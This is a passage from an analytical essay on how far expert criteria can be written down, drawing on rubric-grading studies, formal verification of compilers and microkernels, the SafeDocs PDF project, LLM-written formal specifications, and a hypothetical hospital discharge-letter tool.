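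Several of their own results weaken that conclusion. Most of the gain was in caring. In the second study, novices given the model's steps wrote replies that scored 0.82 points higher for caring than those of novices given the interview steps, and the difference in usefulness was too small to distinguish from chance. The experts had mentioned caring, since "Encourage the student" and "Motivate the student" both appear in the interview version. But each is one of about ten options in a list, whereas the model's version tells the tutor to begin by acknowledging the pupil's effort. About 60 per cent of the replies written with the model's steps opened with something like "Great job" or "Good try". The interviewers seem to have given caring too little prominence, which would be a fault in how they presented the experts' knowledge.

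When GPT-4o had the same 320 exchanges but could write only three steps, novices did no better with those steps than with the interview steps. So here too, what helped may have been a long list of concrete instructions, wherever it came from. Cho and colleagues also tried two sheets of general teaching tips that universities had put online. With these, GPT-4o's replies scored about as well overall as with the steps from the exchanges, but 0.4 and 0.6 points lower on usefulness. That difference is the paper's best evidence that the exchanges contained something specific to tutoring maths.

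A model's scores are also a weak measure of good tutoring. Cho and colleagues did not measure whether pupils learned more, but they asked eight people with tutoring experience to rate 40 replies. The ranking by average rating was similar to GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.71). Agreement was higher for caring (0.79) than for usefulness (0.54), the quality parents pay for. The main results held when they used newer Anthropic models for the whole procedure, but not when they used an older, weaker one.

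The study mostly concerns relational knowledge, with some collective knowledge, since people learn what sounds caring to a child by living among other people. A small change that Cho and colleagues made is as informative about written criteria as their main result. They took their definition of a useful reply from Wang's team, but noticed that it did not penalise a tutor who simply gave the pupil the answer. So they added a sentence saying that useful replies lead pupils to correct themselves "rather than directly providing the answer". Any teacher would have assumed this condition, but the original definition left it out, just as the first attempt at specifying a sorting program left out the items.

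### Criteria that change as people grade

Experts often discover such gaps only when they see an example their criteria don't cover. Shreya Shankar and colleagues called this pattern "criteria drift" in *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024). They watched nine professionals use a tool for checking language model outputs. The tool had them state criteria, grade some outputs, and then build automatic checks that agreed with their grades. The professionals needed criteria to grade the outputs, but they kept revising those criteria because looking at the outputs helped them work out what they wanted.

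Similarly, teachers often update a marking scheme after seeing pupils' mistakes, and then have to re-mark earlier papers. Shankar and colleagues suggest that software should likewise prompt people to regrade.

The criteria might have settled after another hour or two of grading. But they also depended on the particular outputs being graded, so switching to another model, which makes different mistakes, could make them drift again.

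How much this matters for a specification depends on what is changing. If a grader adds "must not invent a phone number" after seeing an invented one, the new criterion states something the grader already cared about. This is relational tacit knowledge, and each revision brings the written criteria closer to a fixed standard. But a grader may also become more lenient after fifty poor answers, or come to like a style that seemed strange at first. In that case the standard itself has changed, and a specification that was accurate may be wrong a few days later. Shankar's observations don't distinguish between these two kinds of change, and both probably occur.

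### Written rubrics against overall verdicts

AI developers now collect large numbers of criteria from experts to test and train language models, usually as rubrics, which are lists of conditions with points attached. For *PRBench* (2025), experts in finance and law wrote conditions that a reader could mark as true or false, each with a weight between −10 and 10. Experts agreed on the validity of the rubrics 93.9 per cent of the time. This agreement is evidence that the listed conditions are valid, but it doesn't show that the lists are complete.

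A better test is to compare rubric scores with experts' overall judgments made without a rubric. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) did this with 51 practising lawyers and 30 tasks typical of large law firms, such as drafting counter-arguments to a brief. For each task, the researchers instructed an AI model to write answers that were excellent, good or intermediate in qualities such as precision and depth of analysis. For some tasks, a lawyer scored one answer from each level using a rubric written by other legal experts. For others, the lawyer compared the answers in pairs and said which was better.

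In the pairwise comparisons, the lawyers chose the answer from the higher level 66.9 per cent of the time. The rubric scores ranked that answer first only 54.2 per cent of the time, when guessing would give 50. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes over a comparison and 4.7 minutes over a rubric.

The gap looks much wider after pooling, because pooling magnifies a modest difference. When Yang and colleagues combined all the lawyers' judgements on each task, the ranking from the comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while the ranking from the rubrics had 0.15. Each pair of levels on each task had about 17 comparisons. If 17 independent voters are each right 66.9 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 93 per cent of the time. If each is right 54.2 per cent of the time, the majority is right about 64 per cent of the time.

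The rubrics did poorly partly because most of their conditions didn't separate answers from different levels. In about three-quarters of cases, two such answers earned the same points on a given condition. The rubrics seem to have covered what any competent answer contains but missed much of what makes one answer better than another.

The missing part may not be tacit. Yang and colleagues mention the possibility that lawyers recognise persuasive force or strategic judgement without being able to list its signs. They are right not to claim this, because the better answers were also longer. When they had lawyers judge 300 more pairs in which the weaker answer was now the longer one, they estimated that length accounted for about 66 per cent of the advantage over guessing. If that share holds throughout, only about 6 of the 17 points remain, which is not far above the 4 points that the rubrics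 managed, though length may have helped the rubric scores too. Length might be a fair sign of thoroughness, but it is easy to put into words.

The advantage of comparisons was smallest among the most senior lawyers, which also points away from tacit knowledge. They should have gained the most if comparisons did better by letting experts use knowledge they can't state. A simpler explanation is that people judge more reliably when they compare two things than when they score one on its own, as the psychologist Louis Thurstone observed in 1927. Because different experts wrote the rubrics for a different purpose, the study can't show that the 51 lawyers would have left the same things out.

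Rubrics can also fail in how their parts are combined, a weakness that more careful writing doesn't easily fix. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared single overall rubrics with versions split into separate criteria, using language models as graders. On one set of tasks, splitting the rubric reduced GPT-4o's agreement with human graders from 0.54 to 0.17 and Llama's from 0.47 to 0.17, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. Splitting did not always reduce agreement, and when it did, the method of adding up the parts was probably one cause. Experts have a sense of how much each criterion matters, and a plain sum leaves out that knowledge.

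Another weakness is the wording of the criteria. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) looks at rubrics whose top level uses absolute terms, such as "Entirely accurate". One model almost never awarded that level, although the human raters often did. Another awarded it to 70 of 117 answers, where the raters had given it to 50 of 120. The same words evidently left room for several thresholds. People who work together usually settle on one threshold without discussing it, a small example of collective tacit knowledge. Restaurant inspectors have the same problem. In work by the legal scholar Daniel Ho, food-safety inspectors who applied the same written code to identical conditions disagreed 60 per cent of the time, and they came closer together when they reviewed one another's work.

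Standards also vary between communities. For *SurveyLens* (2026), a test of AI-written reviews of research, experts chose between three kinds of rubric and picked the one written for their own discipline 85.3 per cent of the time, against 33.3 per cent by chance. They were more divided on the rules for references, which differ less between fields than outline conventions do. These standards also look like collective knowledge, but people could write them down one discipline at a time.

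### How much could the best written criteria capture?

A better rubric might have closed the gap in each of these comparisons. In *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026) tried to address this possibility by searching for the best criteria they could find. They used verdicts that people had already given in their work or leisure, such as which papers a conference accepted, which stories readers voted for and which software changes a project adopted. The data cover 2.8 million texts in seven fields and 42 prediction tasks.

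For each task they built three predictors. The first used only computer programs that check a text, for example by running its code or measuring its length. The second added written criteria, such as "no stumbles read aloud", which a language model applied to each text. The third was a language model trained directly on the texts and verdicts, so it could learn patterns that no one had stated. If the third predicts people's choices better than the second, the written criteria leave out something that affects those choices.

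Each predictor's score is the chance that it ranks a randomly chosen winner above a randomly chosen loser, so guessing scores 0.5. For votes on short stories in an online forum, written criteria scored 0.665 and the trained model scored 0.792. The criteria's gain over guessing was therefore 0.165, which is 57 per cent of the trained model's gain of 0.292.

The objection that they had simply not found enough criteria is the problem of relational knowledge again, because nobody can be sure of having thought of every condition. Spangher and colleagues dealt with it by a method that ecologists use to estimate how many animals they have not yet caught. They searched in rounds and counted how many of the criteria proposed in each round were new. Suppose that 10 of the last 100 proposals were new and that they improved the score by 0.009. The chance that the next proposal is new is then about 10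 per cent, and the estimate for everything still undiscovered is

0.009 × 0.1 / (1 − 0.1) = 0.001.

For the stories, going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the score from 0.607 to 0.665, and the estimated limit was 0.668. That estimate assumes the search finds the important criteria first. The method cannot detect an important criterion that the language models doing the search would never generate.

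The trained model may also have learned something irrelevant, as the horse classifier learned the watermark. Spangher and colleagues looked for such features, including the time of posting, and corrected for them, which lowered the model's score on the stories from 0.79 towards 0.73. At 0.73, the written criteria would capture about 70 per cent, so the gap for this task seems smaller than the headline figure but does not disappear.

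Written criteria captured at least 85 per cent of the predictable preference in coding, mathematics, journalism and law, and between 61 and 85 per cent in humour, fiction and the review of academic papers. On one large forum, criteria such as misdirection captured about 85 per cent of what made a joke popular, though the researchers had expected humour to be among the hardest fields to put into words. To see what the criteria missed, they asked two people to read texts that scored high with the trained model but not on the criteria. The readers mostly mentioned clear writing, a twist or something new. These qualities are easy to name, but it is hard to say what makes a text clear. Novelty also depends on everything else that people have written, which a judge given only one text can't see.

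When the two predictors chose different items from the same group, people had more often preferred the trained model's choice. For citations of academic papers, its choice was the more successful one 4.4 times as often as the other predictor's. For example, in response to a story prompt about a necromancer, the written criteria favoured a scene between a master and an apprentice, full of dialogue and rising tension, while the trained model picked a quiet first-person account with no dialogue.

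Spangher and colleagues claim to have ruled out several other explanations for the gap, but they don't claim that it measures tacit knowledge. They do see a link with Collins's collective tacit knowledge. The written criteria tended to miss more of a judgement when more people took part in it, with a correlation of 0.46 across 28 tasks. For academic papers, the criteria captured 64 per cent of what predicted prizes, which small committees award, and 58 per cent of what predicted citations, which come from the whole field.

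This is suggestive, but the number of judges is a poor measure of what Collins meant. He was talking about knowledge that people acquire by belonging to a society, and the members of a prize committee may belong to a closer-knit one than thousands of strangers voting on a story. Spangher and colleagues themselves suggest that reviewers' judgements are hard to write down because small, closed communities set the standards, which would make the gap larger where there are fewer judges. Large votes also differ from committee decisions in other ways, such as who sees a text and when.

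The study also gives written criteria more help than experts have when asked to state their own, because language models proposed many of the criteria after seeing the verdicts, and a language model interpreted them. A formal specification can't rely on a language model to interpret it, so the comparable figures are those for programs alone, which captured between 13 and 80 per cent of the predictable preference, depending on the task. Some of the shortfall doesn't matter for proofs. On a mathematics question-and-answer website, checks of whether an answer was correct barely predicted which one the questioner would accept, with scores of 0.55 or less, while written criteria such as "brief, inevitable, clear argument" reached about 0.65. A proof doesn't have to be brief or elegant to establish a theorem or for a verifier to check it.

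## Where have complete specifications been written, and what do they still rest on?

People have written formal specifications of software for more than half a century, and others have doubted the practice for nearly as long. De Millo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued in *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* that program verification was "bound to fail", partly because the criteria for real programs are too long, and change too often, for anyone to write them out. The payroll of the French national railways used more than 3,000 pay rates, and the specifications of any reasonable compiler or operating system filled volumes that nobody believed to be complete.

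By 2009 researchers had written formal specifications for a C compiler and for the core of an operating system, and had proved that the programs met them. Earlier predictions about compilers and operating systems were therefore too pessimistic.

### Compilers, ciphers and microkernels

A compiler translates a program from a language that people write, such as C, into low-level code for a processor. The French computer scientist Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote a C compiler called CompCert, together with a proof that a computer can check. What they proved is roughly this:

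for every C program S, if the compiler turns S into low-level code M, then whatever M does is something that S allows.

A program's behavior here means what it reads and writes and whether it ever stops. Specifying exactly which behavior is allowed required defining what each construct of C means and what each processor instruction does. The proof doesn't cover C programs to which the language gives no meaning, such as those that read past the end of an array.

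Even this specification is partial, because a compiler that rejects every program satisfies it, just as the empty list satisfied the first attempt at "sorted". Leroy knew this and relied on ordinary testing to check whether the compiler accepts useful programs.

The proof was still valuable. In 2011 a group at the University of Utah published the results of testing C compilers with randomly generated programs. Over three years they had reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs to compiler developers. The few they found in CompCert were in its unverified parts or came from its written description of a processor, which had left out a limit on how large a number one instruction could hold. After that, they found no case of CompCert producing wrong code in about six years of processor time.

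The operating system was seL4, and an Australian group completed its main proof in 2009. It is a microkernel, the small core of an operating system that controls access to memory and passes messages between other programs. Its specification describes what each request to the kernel may change. The kernel has about 8,700 lines of C. The proof was about 200,000 lines long and took some 20 person-years, including the work on tools.

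Cryptography offers some of the easiest criteria to write. SHA-256 is a function that turns any file into a fingerprint of 256 bits, and its published standard defines the calculation exactly. A programmer can write that calculation in a formal logic, use it as the criterion, and prove that a much faster program gives the same fingerprint for every file. The proof doesn't show that it is hard to make two files with the same fingerprint. People use SHA-256 for that property, but nobody has proved it.

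*Specifications Don't Exist*, an essay from the American formal verification company Galois, lists five features that useful specifications tend to have. They use fairly simple mathematics, are easy to reason about, and describe what happens at a clear boundary between the system and its surroundings. Designers and users agree that the system should match them, and they change little when the system changes. Compilers, cryptographic libraries, microkernels and parsers (programs that read structured data) fit this description, and they are also the main successes of formal verification.

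The essay's hypothesis is that once a good specification exists, proving that a program meets it is expensive but not difficult. Its author bets that people could verify GCC, a very widely used compiler, for less than the $2.2 to 2.4 billion that one series of Marvel films cost.

CompCert and seL4 were new programs designed with proof in mind. Nobody has verified GCC or Linux, which thousands of people have extended over decades. De Millo and colleagues were wrong that nobody could specify a compiler, but they may still be right about most of the compilers and operating systems they had in mind.

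### The PDF project

The Galois essay claims there is reason to believe that nobody can write a precise and coherent specification for most other software. Its main examples are web browsers, word processors and the PDF document format. The author describes asking clients for the specification of some giant system and receiving either two slides or a 7,000-page document in loosely structured prose. When the system doesn't match the document, the client may reply that this doesn't matter, or that they changed it six months ago.

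Some properties of a browser can be specified and proved. In 2012 researchers in San Diego wrote a browser called Quark, in which every request to the network, the screen or stored cookies has to pass through a small verified program. They proved, among other things, that one tab cannot interfere with another. An existing, unverified engine drew the pages, and the proof held whatever that engine did. But nobody has specified the browser's main job, which is to show each web page as it should look.

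PDF looks like an easier case, because it has an official standard, an industry body to maintain it and billions of example files. In 2018 the American military research agency DARPA started a programme called SafeDocs, because attackers were hiding malicious content in documents. Galois received two contracts worth $16.5 million. According to the PDF Association's *Source code*, the programme aimed to treat all valid files as a formal language and to build programs that recognise exactly that language.

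The PDF standard was a thousand pages of English with more than 70 normative references to other documents. Galois created DaeDaLus, a language for describing file formats exactly, and began rewriting the PDF definition in it with the PDF Association, the industry body.

Rewriting the rules exposed gaps in them. Galois' *Room for Disagreement* describes one that dated from the first version of PDF in 1993. A small picture inside a page has a list of properties, each of which the file may name in full or abbreviate, such as "Width" or "W". The standard had no rule for a file that contains both with different values. The researchers made a test file with eight versions of a picture, most of them with such conflicts. Six well-known viewers displayed the file differently, and some used the value under the full name for one property and the value under the abbreviation for another.

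A working group of the PDF Association could reasonably have ruled that such a file is not a PDF, that the last value counts, or that the full name always takes precedence. After discussing the matter, it decided that the abbreviation takes precedence.

DARPA (2023) reported in *DARPA's SafeDocs Creates Safer Documents for Safer Computing* that the SafeDocs programme had filed 117 clarifications to the PDF standard by June 2023, of which 88 were fully resolved. Participants also produced a definition of PDF's data objects that both people and machines can read.

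According to the Galois essay, however, the finished specification matched neither what real PDF readers do nor what people agree they should do. The main reason is commercial. When a document won't open, users blame the PDF reader, not the program that made the file, so every reader repairs faulty files, each slightly differently. In a large collection of PDFs, some were clearly sound and some clearly malicious, but the researchers could not classify the majority as either good or bad.

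The project did better as engineering than this suggests. Diatchki, Dodds and colleagues (2024), who developed DaeDaLus, report in *Daedalus* that testers acting as attackers examined their PDF reader and several others, and found defects in all but theirs. A program can follow its own description faithfully and safely even if other people mean something slightly different by "PDF".

### Unspoken knowledge or unmade decisions?

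Little of this failure seems to come from tacit knowledge in Polanyi's sense. What each PDF reader does with a faulty file is written explicitly in its source code, but the sixty or so programs differ. In the case of "Width" and "W", experts had no unspoken sense of the right answer for an interviewer to draw out, because there was no right answer until the working group chose one.

The Galois author ran into the same problem when trying to write specifications with clients. When asked whether the system should allow some behaviour, clients typically replied that they had never thought about that situation. They resemble the graders who worked out their criteria while grading, except that clients often have no example in front of them and no reason to care.

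Web pages once had a similar problem, because each browser repaired badly written pages in its own way. The makers of the main browsers then agreed, in the HTML5 standard, on a procedure that turns any sequence of characters, however faulty, into one definite page structure. So negotiation can sometimes settle this kind of disagreement. It helped that a few companies make nearly all browsers, whereas PDF has far more viewing programs, and people expect PDF files from the 1990s to keep opening.

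People probably rely on tacit knowledge when they decide which faults are harmless. DARPA reports research suggesting that most PDF software follows unofficial standards, set by which faulty files other programs accept. Developers learn these standards by seeing which files their users expect to open, which is close to Collins's collective tacit knowledge. Deciding how to repair a damaged page also takes a sense of how its author probably meant it to look.

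Of the clarifications filed, 88, or three-quarters, were resolved, which suggests that most of the gaps people managed to isolate needed only a decision. This doesn't show how much of the remaining confusion could be settled that way, because a gap that someone can state as a clear question is already one of the easier ones.

### Turning requests into formulas

Because people find specifications laborious to write, language models might write them instead. In 2026 Shuvendu Lahiri of Microsoft Research called this task "intent formalization" and described it as a grand challenge for reliable coding. Researchers measure performance on it with collections of small programming problems, each described in English.

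VERINA and CLEVER, both from 2025, are tests in which a model writes a specification, a program and a proof in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. VERINA compares the specification with a reference written in advance, mostly by trying examples, while CLEVER requires a proof that the two are equivalent. COINS, a test from *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), uses input-output pairs instead of a reference specification. A model must prove that the specification accepts each of hundreds of correct pairs per problem. COINS also checks ten wrong pairs, to catch specifications that accept too much.

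In *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*, Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) reran CLEVER with AI agents that could use Lean, read its error messages and try again.

| Test | Models from | Best result for specifications | Best result for the whole task |
|---|---|---|---|
| VERINA | 2025 | Right and complete for about half the problems | Proofs for fewer than 1 in 20 |
| CLEVER, original run | 2025 | Equivalent to the reference for 3 of 161 | 1 of 161 |
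| CLEVER, run by Sosso and colleagues | Early 2026 | Equivalent to the reference for 67 of 161; judged valid for 159 | 59 of 161 by CLEVER's rule; 151 of 157 by the looser one |
| COINS | Late 2025 | Accepted all correct pairs and no wrong ones for 46 of 164 | Not tested |

The low score on COINS is misleading, since the prover's weakness often explained a missing proof. Yang and colleagues had also written specifications for all 164 problems by hand and reviewed them carefully. The strongest model could prove that these accepted the correct pairs for only 50 problems, against 46 for the specifications it had written itself. Where the models did fail, they mostly wrote invalid formulas and seldom misunderstood the problem. Their task was easier than working from a user's request, because they saw a correct program as well as the description.

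The gap between 67 and 159 in the new CLEVER results has a more surprising cause. Sosso and colleagues found arguable errors in 80 of the 161 reference specifications, which people had written, and CLEVER's creators reviewed and accepted every finding. Many were slips in the notation. The most common was to write "and" where the condition needed "if". Division with a remainder shows the effect. The condition should be

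if b > 0, then a = b × q + r, with r at least 0 and less than b.

The formula "b > 0 and a = b × q + r" requires every input to have a positive b. The program doesn't choose its input, so no answer can satisfy the formula when b is zero.

Such a slip can also cause a false pass in the equivalence check. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if exactly the same programs meet them, so two specifications that no program can meet will pass, whatever they were supposed to mean. Claude Opus 4.6 proved two equivalences involving flawed entries in this way.

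Trying to prove programs correct also failed to reveal most of the errors. Claude proved that its programs met 34 of the flawed specifications, and such proofs look no different from proofs against correct specifications.

In 13 more cases the English description had two defensible readings, and the model chose a different one from the reference. Most such mismatches concerned unusual inputs. For example, a request for the largest number in a list leaves open what to do with an empty list. Sosso and colleagues asked Claude to list every reasonable reading of 105 problems that it had not yet matched. Claude produced 290 readings, of which 15 matched the reference.

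The figure of 159 needs some caution because the agents themselves judged whether their specifications were valid, and the researchers checked the top system's arguments by inspection. The problems are also short and come from a collection that has been public since 2021, so the models may have seen solutions. Still, writing a formula for a small, clearly described task no longer seems to be the hard part.

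AI systems have also become much better at proving programs correct. In the original CLEVER run, the best system proved its programs correct for 14 of 161 problems, with up to ten minutes for each. In the new run, GPT-5.4 did so for 105, including 72 of the 78 with sound references. These problems are exercises, not microkernels, but the Galois author expects the trend to continue. The author predicts that people will quickly verify every compiler and microkernel and then be stuck, because even Claude can't tell them what to want.

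Another problem gets worse as proofs become easier to produce. If one model writes the specification, the program and the proof, a successful proof shows only that the model's program matches its own specification. Good scores on the separate steps therefore don't ensure a good overall result, as *Self-Spec Verifiable Code Generation* (2026) points out. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) examines models that receive both a request and a program that may be faulty. A model that copies the program's fault into the specification will get a valid proof. De Millo and colleagues raised this objection in 1979, writing that a proof has value only if people derive the specification and the program independently.

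### Does every formula need a reader?

Polanyi thought that written knowledge would always depend on tacit understanding, however much work went into specifications. In *The Logic of Tacit Inference* he argued that explicit knowledge is useful only to someone who tacitly understands and applies it, so that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable".

Duguid described the same regress for codebooks, where each text needs another to explain it. It ends only when a reader understands something, such as the sign ≤, without a further text.

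Collins took a related point about rules from Ludwig Wittgenstein. A pupil who misunderstands "add 2" could also misread any rule we gave to correct him. Wittgenstein concluded in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) that rules can still settle what to do, because there must be a way of following a rule that is not an interpretation of it. This way of following a rule shows in what trained people ordinarily do. Wittgenstein therefore relies on a shared practice rather than on the personal act of understanding that Polanyi describes.

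Lewis Carroll showed in 1895 that the same regress affects logic. In his dialogue, a tortoise accepts A and "if A, then B", but won't accept B until Achilles writes down that anyone who accepts those two statements must accept B. When Achilles does, the tortoise asks for another rule connecting all three statements to B. Adding written rules never completes the argument, because someone still has to apply a rule of inference to reach B.

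A computer escapes this regress without understanding anything. Its circuits produce B from A and "if A, then B" because its engineers built them to. Collins calls this kind of process string transformation. In his 2010 book he wrote that Polanyi's claim was "evidently wrong", because string transformation was explicit knowledge without tacit knowledge. Lowney, who reviewed the book, pointed out that Collins denied this a few lines later. Collins replied that the remark had been a joke, perhaps an ill-advised one. He only wanted to replace Polanyi's sentence with a plainer one, "strings must be interpreted before they are meaningful".

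So Collins ends up agreeing with Polanyi about knowledge, but his idea shows why a verifier can still do its job. If we replaced the word "sorted" with "blurg" throughout a specification and its proof, the verifier would still accept the proof, because checking the steps takes no interpretation. People do have to interpret the formula to know whether it is what they wanted and whether its description of a processor or a network fits the real one.

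De Millo and colleagues' basic logical objection to verification was that a requirement starts out informal and a program is formal, so at some point someone must pass from one to the other, and that step can't itself be formal. They thought this self-evident and were distressed to learn that others disputed it. Nothing since has refuted it. A model that drafts the formula takes the informal step for the user, but somebody still has to decide whether the draft is right.

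But this limit applies equally to every specification, so it can't explain why people succeeded with SHA-256 and failed with PDF. The difference is how far competent readers agree. Anyone who knows the notation will read the sorting condition about counts the same way. Polanyi may be right that they rely on tacit understanding to do so, but in this case it does no harm.

De Millo and colleagues' main argument was different, and it has aged less well. They held that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process, in which colleagues read the proof, retell it, use it and find its mistakes. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem, which says that four colours are enough for any map, stood for eleven years before someone found the flaw. They said nobody would read the proof of a program, since 300 lines of code might need 20,000 lines of proof. They also thought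 fully automatic verifiers were impossible, and predicted that a verifier would always return "NOT VERIFIED" for a real program.

They were right that hardly anyone reads such proofs. But people can trust a proof they haven't read if a small, well-examined program has checked every step, as one did for the proof of the four-colour theorem that Georges Gonthier completed in 2005. The social process is still necessary for specifications. The agents, and then the researchers, found CLEVER's flawed references by comparing each one with its English description, and a committee had to settle the question about PDF pictures.

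### Sixteen bugs in three verified systems

Even when the proof is sound and the specification has been agreed, mistakes can still enter where the formal text meets what lies outside it. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) looked for such mistakes in distributed systems, which are groups of computers that cooperate over a network and should keep working when some of them fail. They studied three systems with machine-checked proofs, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs.

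None of the bugs was in the verified protocols, the rules the computers follow to keep their data consistent. The researchers spent more than eight months on the study and searched specifically for protocol bugs. These protocols are notoriously hard to implement, and mature systems without proofs have many protocol bugs.

Eleven of the bugs were in the "shim layer", the code that connects the verified part to the network and the disk, and nine of these could make servers crash or hang. The proofs relied on false assumptions about this layer. Verdi's programmers assumed that a server reading from the network would receive a whole request at once, when it may receive only part. Verdi also separated commands with spaces and line breaks but did not handle line breaks inside a command, so a client could insert extra commands. Chapar depended on the network being reliable, so when the network delivered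 an old update twice, the second copy could overwrite newer data.

One of the eleven involved code that a tool had generated from the verified program. The code crashed when one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, because a function ran out of a kind of memory that the proof didn't cover.

Three more bugs were in the verification tools. Two of them could make the tools report success for incorrect programs, in one case when another process interrupted the verifier at the wrong moment.

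Almost none of these mistakes involved knowledge that nobody could put into words. It is well documented that a network may split or repeat messages, but the programmers overlooked this or forgot that their proof depended on how the network behaves. One bug arose partly because the manual for a programming library left out how a function behaves after an error. Collins would call this kind of gap relational, and the library's developers confirmed the problem as soon as someone asked.

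The study covers only three research prototypes and 16 bugs, and looks mainly at source code and specifications, so the proportions may not hold elsewhere. But its finding that the faults lie in parts the proof relies on but does not cover agrees with the Utah group's experience of CompCert.

The other two bugs were in specifications. One was in a test program for Chapar that was supposed to check that a photo had arrived before the post announcing it. The program mistakenly checked the post twice and did not check the photo, so the test could never fail.

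The other bug was in IronFleet's specification, which didn't require the system to recognise repeated requests. A computer sends its request again when the reply gets lost, so a system that doesn't recognise the repeat might take £100 from a customer who asked once to withdraw £50. IronFleet's program did recognise repeats, but when Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to switch the feature off, the verifier still accepted the program.

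When Fonseca and colleagues reported this, the developers answered that they already knew. The system was supposed to be "linearizable", a term with a mathematical definition from 1990, and they understood this not to require the system to carry out each request exactly once. Fonseca and colleagues thought most users would expect it to do so. The two groups agreed on what the specification required but disagreed on whether it captured what people wanted. The developers left the specification unchanged and added an English comment to the source code explaining that it doesn't cover exactly-once behaviour.

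## What can be done about the part that stays unwritten?

The comment by IronFleet's developers warns readers about a gap in the specification but gives no assurance about it. At least four methods can give some assurance about what a proof leaves out, and a hospital discharge letter illustrates how they differ.

A discharge letter explains to a patient and their family doctor what was wrong, which medicines the patient should take and what should happen next. The Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *AI to cut paperwork to free up doctors’ time for patients* (2025) describes a tool under development at Chelsea and Westminster, a British hospital trust. A language model extracts details such as diagnoses and test results from the patient's record and drafts the letter, and the clinician responsible for the patient then reviews the whole draft.

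Suppose the letter is for Mrs Reid, who is 78, lives alone and is recovering from pneumonia. She is allergic to penicillin. A scan showed a small shadow on her lung, which is probably harmless, but she should have another scan in three months.

### Sorting the letter's requirements

Some of the requirements are easy to write formally. One is that no medicine in the letter belongs to a family that her record lists as an allergy. This requires a table of medicines and their families, because the letter might name co-amoxiclav, which is a penicillin. Pharmacists already keep such tables.

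The rule for doses looks just as easy: each medicine's daily dose must be within its limit. But suppose the letter prescribes a gram of paracetamol four times a day, which is the usual adult maximum, and two tablets of co-codamol four times a day, which is also within its limit. Each co-codamol tablet contains half a gram of paracetamol, so Mrs Reid would take 8 grams a day, twice the maximum. The condition has to be about ingredients:

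for every ingredient i, the total daily dose of i from all the medicines in the letter is no more than the limit for i in this patient.

Other requirements would take a lot of work to write. The letter should mention every finding that needs follow-up, but somebody would have to decide which results those are, for hundreds of tests and for patients of different ages and illnesses. Radiologists have published rules of this kind for shadows on the lung.

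Deciding what Mrs Reid needs to hear takes judgement. The word "shadow" may frighten her so much that she doesn't take in the advice about her antibiotics. "Come back if you feel worse" may not be enough for someone who hates to bother doctors. Her own doctor would have a sense of this, but it would be hard to turn into a rule for all patients.

Real drafts have faults of all these sorts. TechTarget's *Agentic AI discharge summaries linked to safety, clinician wellbeing* reports on a ten-week pilot at Stanford, in which a language model drafted summaries every night for 11 hospital doctors. The doctors gave detailed feedback on 100 drafts and found omissions in 25, inaccuracies in 20 and invented material in 2. They thought 88 had no potential for harm. Some drafts omitted plans for stable long-term conditions, and a rule could require a plan for every condition on the patient's list. Others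 left out doubts about the diagnosis or gave some details too little emphasis, and it is much harder to write a rule for these faults.

### Proving the part that people can write

Nobody knows how to prove that a large language model will never write a dangerous dose. The hospital can avoid the problem as the Quark browser did, by putting a small program that people can verify between the model and the patient. This program reads the letter's table of medicines and blocks any letter that breaks the rules. The statement to prove is then about the small program:

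for every draft x, if the program releases x, the medicines in x's table meet the allergy and dose conditions.

This holds however badly the model behaves, but the proof depends on the record and the reference tables. If nobody wrote down Mrs Reid's allergy, the program will release a letter that prescribes penicillin. The proof also covers only the table of medicines, so the text underneath could still tell her to finish the antibiotics she has at home. The hospital could forbid the model to mention medicines in the text, but then the letter couldn't explain why her tablets have changed.

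### Narrowing the setting

The hospital can also simplify the task until rules suffice, which Autor called environmental control. One way is to stop using the model for parts of the letter. *Automated generation of discharge summaries* reports an average of 2.84 mistakes per letter in 25 letters that a model wrote in German. The patient's age was wrong in a third of them, because the model had to work it out from the dates. The researchers propose calculating the age beforehand and giving it to the model. A hospital could likewise copy the table of medicines directly from its prescribing system.

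Another way is to limit which patients get an automatic letter. After a routine cataract operation, for example, most patients need similar information. Eye surgeons could write a dozen standard paragraphs with a rule for each, such as "include paragraph 4 if and only if the patient takes blood thinners". The hospital would then have a complete specification, and a proof could cover the whole letter.

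The surgeons still use judgement, but in advance, when they decide what cataract patients need to hear. Someone also has to decide which patients count as routine. A cautious rule such as "the record contains no other diagnosis" would exclude most people old enough to have cataracts. Mrs Reid would not get an automatic letter under any rule of this kind.

### Drawing out the criterion with examples

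People who can't state a requirement in advance can often say whether a particular result is right. Researchers have tried this mostly with requests for computer programs, because a computer can run a program on an example and compare the result with what the user wanted.

*LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation* (Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues, 2024) describes a system called TiCoder. When a user asks for a program, a language model writes several candidates and a number of tests, each with an input and an expected output. TiCoder runs every test on every candidate, then asks the user whether the test that splits the candidates most evenly is correct. If four of eight candidates pass that test, either answer removes four. Five questions that always split the candidates in half would be enough to pick one out of 32.

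*Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) gives the example of a request to find the elements that two lists share. The request leaves open whether the result should include duplicates, so TiCoder asks the user whether the lists 1, 2, 2 and 2, 2, 3 should give 2, 2. If the user answers no, the result should contain each shared element only once.

Fakhoury and colleagues tested the idea on 15 programmers from industry and universities. In each of three tasks, the programmers had to find the one correct program among five suggestions. Without TiCoder, they succeeded 40 per cent of the time. With TiCoder, they first judged two tests as right or wrong, and they succeeded 84 per cent of the time, took no longer and found the work less demanding. In a third version, they had to supply the expected output themselves and succeeded 64 per cent of the time, but the gain over working without TiCoder was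 not statistically significant.

The researchers had picked tests that would remove one or two wrong suggestions from the five. That raises the chance that a random guess is right from 20 per cent to between 25 and 33 per cent, which explains only a small part of the rise from 40 to 84.

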